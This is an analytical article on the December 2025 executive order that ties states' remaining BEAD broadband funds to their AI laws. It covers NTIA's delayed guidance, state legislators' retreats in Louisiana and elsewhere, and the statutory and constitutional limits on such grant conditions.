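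Defenders of state lawmaking reply, as critics of the moratorium did, that Congress has not passed national rules to replace the state ones. State laws can also differ without conflicting. A company can tell customers in Utah that they are talking to a machine and also refrain from imitating singers' voices in Tennessee, although each duty adds some cost.

The total cost of differences between state AI laws is an empirical question, and Roth's texts give no figures for it. The cost depends partly on how companies respond. Compliance would be expensive if they built fifty separate systems, but they would need only one if they followed the strictest state's rules everywhere, as Roth expects platforms to do with foreign speech codes. In that case, the objection is mostly about who gets to write the rules, which is a fair question but separate from cost.

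Even if Thierer is right about a national rule, it doesn't follow that BEAD is the way to get one. NTIA has a direct stake in state broadband rules because it is paying companies to build networks, the law requires those companies to be financially sound, and the state rules Roth attacked apply to them. State AI laws mostly regulate developers and the businesses that use their products, few of which have anything to do with BEAD.

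Roth's remark at Brookings points to the best available link between state AI laws and broadband. If a broad state law covered the software that providers use to manage traffic, it could raise the cost of running a rural network. Her Hudson reasoning would then support exempting that software, or at most the BEAD providers that use it, but not penalizing a state for a law about hiring or chatbots.

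The link is even weaker for the money at stake in the December 2025 order, because non-deployment funds are what remains after a state has paid for its networks. California would have roughly $440 million left, before administrative costs. Withholding that money would not make the state's rural networks cheaper to run or less likely to fail.

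## The December 2025 order and NTIA's delayed notice on state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, with Senator Cruz and Commerce Secretary Lutnick beside him. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI and argues that fifty different sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Congress had not enacted such a standard, so he directed federal agencies to act against state laws in the meantime. One of their tools is the BEAD money states have left after paying for construction.

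### From a list of laws to a loss of money

The funding condition depends on two documents. The first is an evaluation of existing state AI laws, which Lutnick had 90 days to publish and which must identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy. Trump did not define "onerous", but the evaluation must at least identify laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Commerce decides which other laws to include after consulting four White House advisers. The only state law Trump singled out is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he argues may push models to produce false results.

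The second document is a policy notice from NTIA, due on the same day. It must make states with laws on the list ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" and describe how differing state AI laws threaten BEAD networks. Roth has not made this version of the patchwork argument in her own speeches.

Lutnick is formally responsible for compiling the list. But the order bases the evaluation on 47 U.S.C. 902(b), which sets out NTIA's functions, so Roth's staff may well do much of the work.

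Other agencies must review their discretionary grants and determine whether they can require states not to enact conflicting AI laws. A state that already has such a law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it receives the money. The BEAD clause has no such option. NTIA could perhaps add one, but under the order's wording a state with a listed law is ineligible.

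The order exempts laws on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI only from the preemption bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. It does not stop Commerce from putting a child-safety law on its list, but the White House has said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story.

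### Nearly nine months past the deadline

The 90 days ran out on March 11, 2026. In February, NTIA seemed to be planning a narrow condition. Fierce Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick blasts SpaceX’s proposed BEAD rider* reported that Brooke Donilon, the agency's chief of staff, said she expected the guidance to affect "a handful of states". She also told a telecommunications industry meeting that NTIA was trying to narrow the definition of an onerous law. Asked at a Senate hearing on February 10 about denying states money over their AI laws, Lutnick replied that he was "not sufficiently familiar to answer".

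On March 6, Roth postponed the guidance. She said the agency needed more time to review public comments on how to spend the $21 billion (NTIA, 2026). It had received 188 written comments and heard from 175 speakers. She did not mention AI laws, but the delay also applied to the guidance on them, because NTIA had planned to decide which states could spend the money at the same time as what they could spend it on, as Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) pointed out.

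Lutnick returned to the Senate on April 22 and said he expected a plan "over the next two months". Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked how states were supposed to comply with the "onerous" standard, and whether it meant "Don't legislate or do any policymaking in the AI space". Lutnick answered that everyone should work together on best practices "so we don't have a patchwork", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’* (2026). His answer gave a reason for wanting a standard but did not help legislators tell whether a particular bill would count as onerous.

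Two days later, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce had produced neither the list nor the broadband notice. The missing list also holds up another part of the order, because the FCC does not have to consider a national reporting standard for AI models until Commerce has identified the onerous laws.

Roth gave her fullest public answer on the condition at a House subcommittee hearing on June 30, when Doris Matsui of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked her about it. Roth said that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship" but that NTIA had made "no final decision" on the notice. "I'm not going to prejudge outcomes before we've completed our review," she added, and promised that the result "will comply with the law", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). She did not take a position on the condition.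 Her promise does not reveal much, because the order already limits the condition to what federal law allows, and the dispute is about what the law allows.

She also told the subcommittee that guidance on the leftover money would come "this summer". Part of it came on September 3, when NTIA announced a new round of construction proposals for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, for instance because the FCC's maps had changed. Senator Dan Sullivan said this could make over 5,000 more locations in Alaska eligible. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that NTIA left other uses to "subsequent guidance", and did not mention any test for AI laws in the new round.

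The order may not require a condition on state AI laws in the new round. It makes states with onerous AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds", and money that builds networks is deployment money. If NTIA reads the order this way, it would not have to withhold money it moves into the new round from those states. NTIA did not announce how much of the $21 billion the round would use.

The agency said the next day that further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). On September 30, six senators wrote to Lutnick and Roth to press for the guidance. Jeanne Shaheen (D-N.H.) and Susan Collins (R-Maine) led the letter, and the signers included Bill Cassidy (R-La.) (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

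There is no public sign that NTIA had issued the notice on AI laws, or that Commerce had published its list, by early December 2026. California's dispute with the administration in November was about broadband rules, chiefly net neutrality, not the state's AI laws.

The delay has broadened the threat in one respect. Commerce has to evaluate "existing" state laws. If it had published its list on time, a state law passed in May would not have been on it, at least until Commerce updated it. Now the list could include any law that states enacted in 2026.

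### States that backed down before there was a rule

Louisiana's construction plan costs just under $500 million, over $850 million less than its allocation. If Commerce listed one of the state's laws, Louisiana would keep the construction money but could lose the rest. State officials estimate that roughly $800 million is at risk, according to The Center Square, a news service.

Louisiana's legislators filed nearly 20 AI bills for the session that began in March 2026. About three weeks into the session, six of them confirmed that they were shelving seven bills, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). Senator Jay Luneau, a Democrat, dropped a bill on how health insurers use AI after he learned that it could cost the state broadband money. Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican, withdrew one bill to protect musicians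 against AI imitations and another to make employers disclose their use of AI. Governor Jeff Landry had told Cox that Trump administration officials opposed his bills, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). Cox said he liked his bills, but the state's rural parishes needed broadband and he was "not going to do anything to hurt that".

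These statements are good evidence that the threat changed what some legislators did, since both men named the money as their reason. Legislators also faced other pressure. The Pelican Institute, a conservative think tank close to Landry, had publicly urged them to drop AI proposals, and the Senate president said he had heard worries about unintended consequences for industries that already use AI, such as health care. Landry's spokeswoman would not say whether he had asked for the withdrawals because of broadband funding.

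Cox also seems to have feared a larger loss than the order could cause. The networks in Louisiana's approved plan are deployment projects, so his bills did not endanger them. The state could instead lose money for other purposes that rural parishes may want, such as training, permitting or emergency communications.

Some legislators may also have given up more than the White House wanted. One shelved bill would have limited how chatbots interact with children, but the administration had said in a March 20 policy paper that states should remain free to pass laws protecting children. Bills against AI-generated sexual images of minors continued to advance and won unanimous votes, and five legislators were still pursuing at least six other AI bills.

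Lawmakers in other states had similar fears. *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that a bill on liability for harm caused by AI stalled in the Missouri Senate because lawmakers feared losing nearly $900 million in remaining broadband funds. In Virginia, Delegate Cliff Hayes turned a bill to certify trustworthy AI providers into a study. He told Radio IQ (2026) that $1.48 billion was at stake, but that figure is Virginia's whole BEAD allocation, which includes construction money that the order does not affect.

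Utah is a weaker example of BEAD's influence. A bill by Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, on frontier AI (the most capable models) died in 2026 after the White House sent a letter opposing it. Louisiana Illuminator attributes the Utah legislators' retreat to fear of angering Trump and does not link it to broadband money. Utah had BEAD funds to lose, but the Republicans who control its legislature also had reason to avoid a fight with a president of their own party, and the bill might have died without any funding condition.

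Other states went ahead. Illinois lawmakers passed a bill, nearly unanimously, that requires large AI developers to hire independent auditors. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press. At the time, Illinois and California were the only states still waiting for NTIA to approve their construction plans. The governor signed the bill in July, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). NTIA had approved the state's plan by the end of August, so Illinois did not lose its construction money over the new law, but it is still unclear whether it will lose its non-deployment funds.

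Legislators across the country introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data privacy. The order evidently did not stop states from trying to regulate AI. But the number of bills introduced doesn't show how many were later weakened or withdrawn by their sponsors, and in Louisiana the threat of losing money led sponsors to do this. As of mid-June, the Associated Press had found no indication that the administration had withheld money from any state over an AI law.

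### What the 2021 law allows

A president cannot add conditions to a grant unless Congress has given him or his agencies that power. Trump's order cites 47 U.S.C. 1702(e), the part of the 2021 law that governs how NTIA approves states' proposals, and 1702(f), which lists what states may do with the money.

The administration's best argument is that these provisions give Roth discretion. She judges whether a proposal is "in the public interest" and can approve uses that Congress did not list. In June 2025, NTIA withdrew its earlier approvals of non-deployment spending. It could therefore argue that states need new approval and that it may consider their AI laws before granting it.

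The statute's text mostly favors the states. The public-interest test applies to the proposed spending, and a law about hiring software has no bearing on whether a digital skills class, for example, is a good use of money. Roth can add eligible uses, but that power does not let her bar a state from the uses Congress listed. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) argued in a March letter to the administration that NTIA cannot limit how a state spends the funds if the use fits the statute. The timing also helps the states, because NTIA has approved all 56 final proposals, and under the statute that approval releases the rest of a state's allocation.

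NTIA has more freedom over uses that are not on Congress's list. Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska, for example, wants the leftover money to pay for precision agriculture, which relies on sensors and connected machinery. States can spend BEAD funds on that only if Roth agrees. If "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" covered only such uses, the condition would be easier to defend in court but would worry state legislatures much less.

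The House Democrats also called withholding the money "a clear impoundment of appropriated funds". An impoundment occurs when the executive branch refuses to spend money Congress has provided. The label fits if NTIA holds on to the money, but less well if NTIA gives a state's share to other states, as the 2021 law requires when a state fails to use its allocation by the deadline. The excluded state would then complain that NTIA had kept it from using the money. In a June letter, the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026) described the funds as "state allocations", not a federal reserve, and reminded Lutnick that he had promised the Senate to follow the statute exactly.

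Matsui (2026) objected in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* that Congress "certainly never authorized NTIA to override state AI laws". The order doesn't quite do that, since a state that gives up the money can keep enforcing its law. She was more exact when she told Roth at the same hearing that Congress did not make broadband funding depend on whether a state regulates AI.

A close precedent is Trump's 2017 order telling officials to deny federal grants to cities that limited their cooperation with immigration authorities. San Francisco sued, and in 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that he could not do this without authorization from Congress. That order also told officials to act only as far as the law allowed, but the court did not think this wording made the order lawful.

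### Limits that bind Congress too

Even if a court found that the 2021 law gives NTIA this power, the condition would still have to meet the Supreme Court's requirements for federal grants to states.

In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Court compared a grant to a contract. Congress must state its conditions clearly, so that states know what they are agreeing to, and the government may not surprise them with new conditions after they have accepted. The BEAD statute does not mention AI, and nearly all the states had signed their award agreements by the time Roth told Congress that she had made no decision on AI laws. The administration could reply that states have known since June 2025 that new rules for the leftover money were still to come, and that they can still turn the money down. That is a fair answer to the charge of surprise, but it does not show where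 Congress stated the condition.

A condition must also relate to the purpose of the grant. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, because differing ages encouraged young people to drive across state lines to drink. Trump wants NTIA to explain in its notice how state AI laws threaten broadband, which looks like an effort to meet this requirement, as a Broadband Breakfast story reposted on longform.social observed. Roth's remark about a "symbiotic relationship" could serve the same purpose. Courts have been lenient on this point since *Dole*, so a loose connection might be enough. But NTIA would have to explain how a law like the one Luneau proposed for health insurers affects a rural network.

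The states' weakest constitutional argument is coercion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding, more than a tenth of an average state's budget, to make them expand the program. In *Dole*, South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of 1 percent of its budget, which the Court considered mild encouragement. Louisiana's $850 million is a one-time sum in a state that spends tens of billions of dollars a year, and its construction grant is not at risk. Cox and Luneau clearly felt pressure, but a judge would probably see a hard choice rather than compulsion.

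### No lawsuit yet

No state is known to have sued over the AI condition. A state would have trouble suing before NTIA issues its notice, because courts generally review an agency's final decisions, not its plans. The delay therefore protects the condition from court review while legislators keep reacting to it. When Trump signed the order, Blair Levin, a former FCC official, told Fierce Network that states would press for a definition of "onerous", or might choose not to fight to get the money sooner. Both have happened, but the states that gave way have not received the money either.

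Congress could probably use its review procedure for agency rules to overturn an NTIA notice on AI laws. The procedure lets both chambers pass a resolution overturning a rule by simple majorities, and in December 2025 Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office found that it applied to NTIA's June policy notice. Matsui is also co-sponsoring a bill to repeal the order. Either measure would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.
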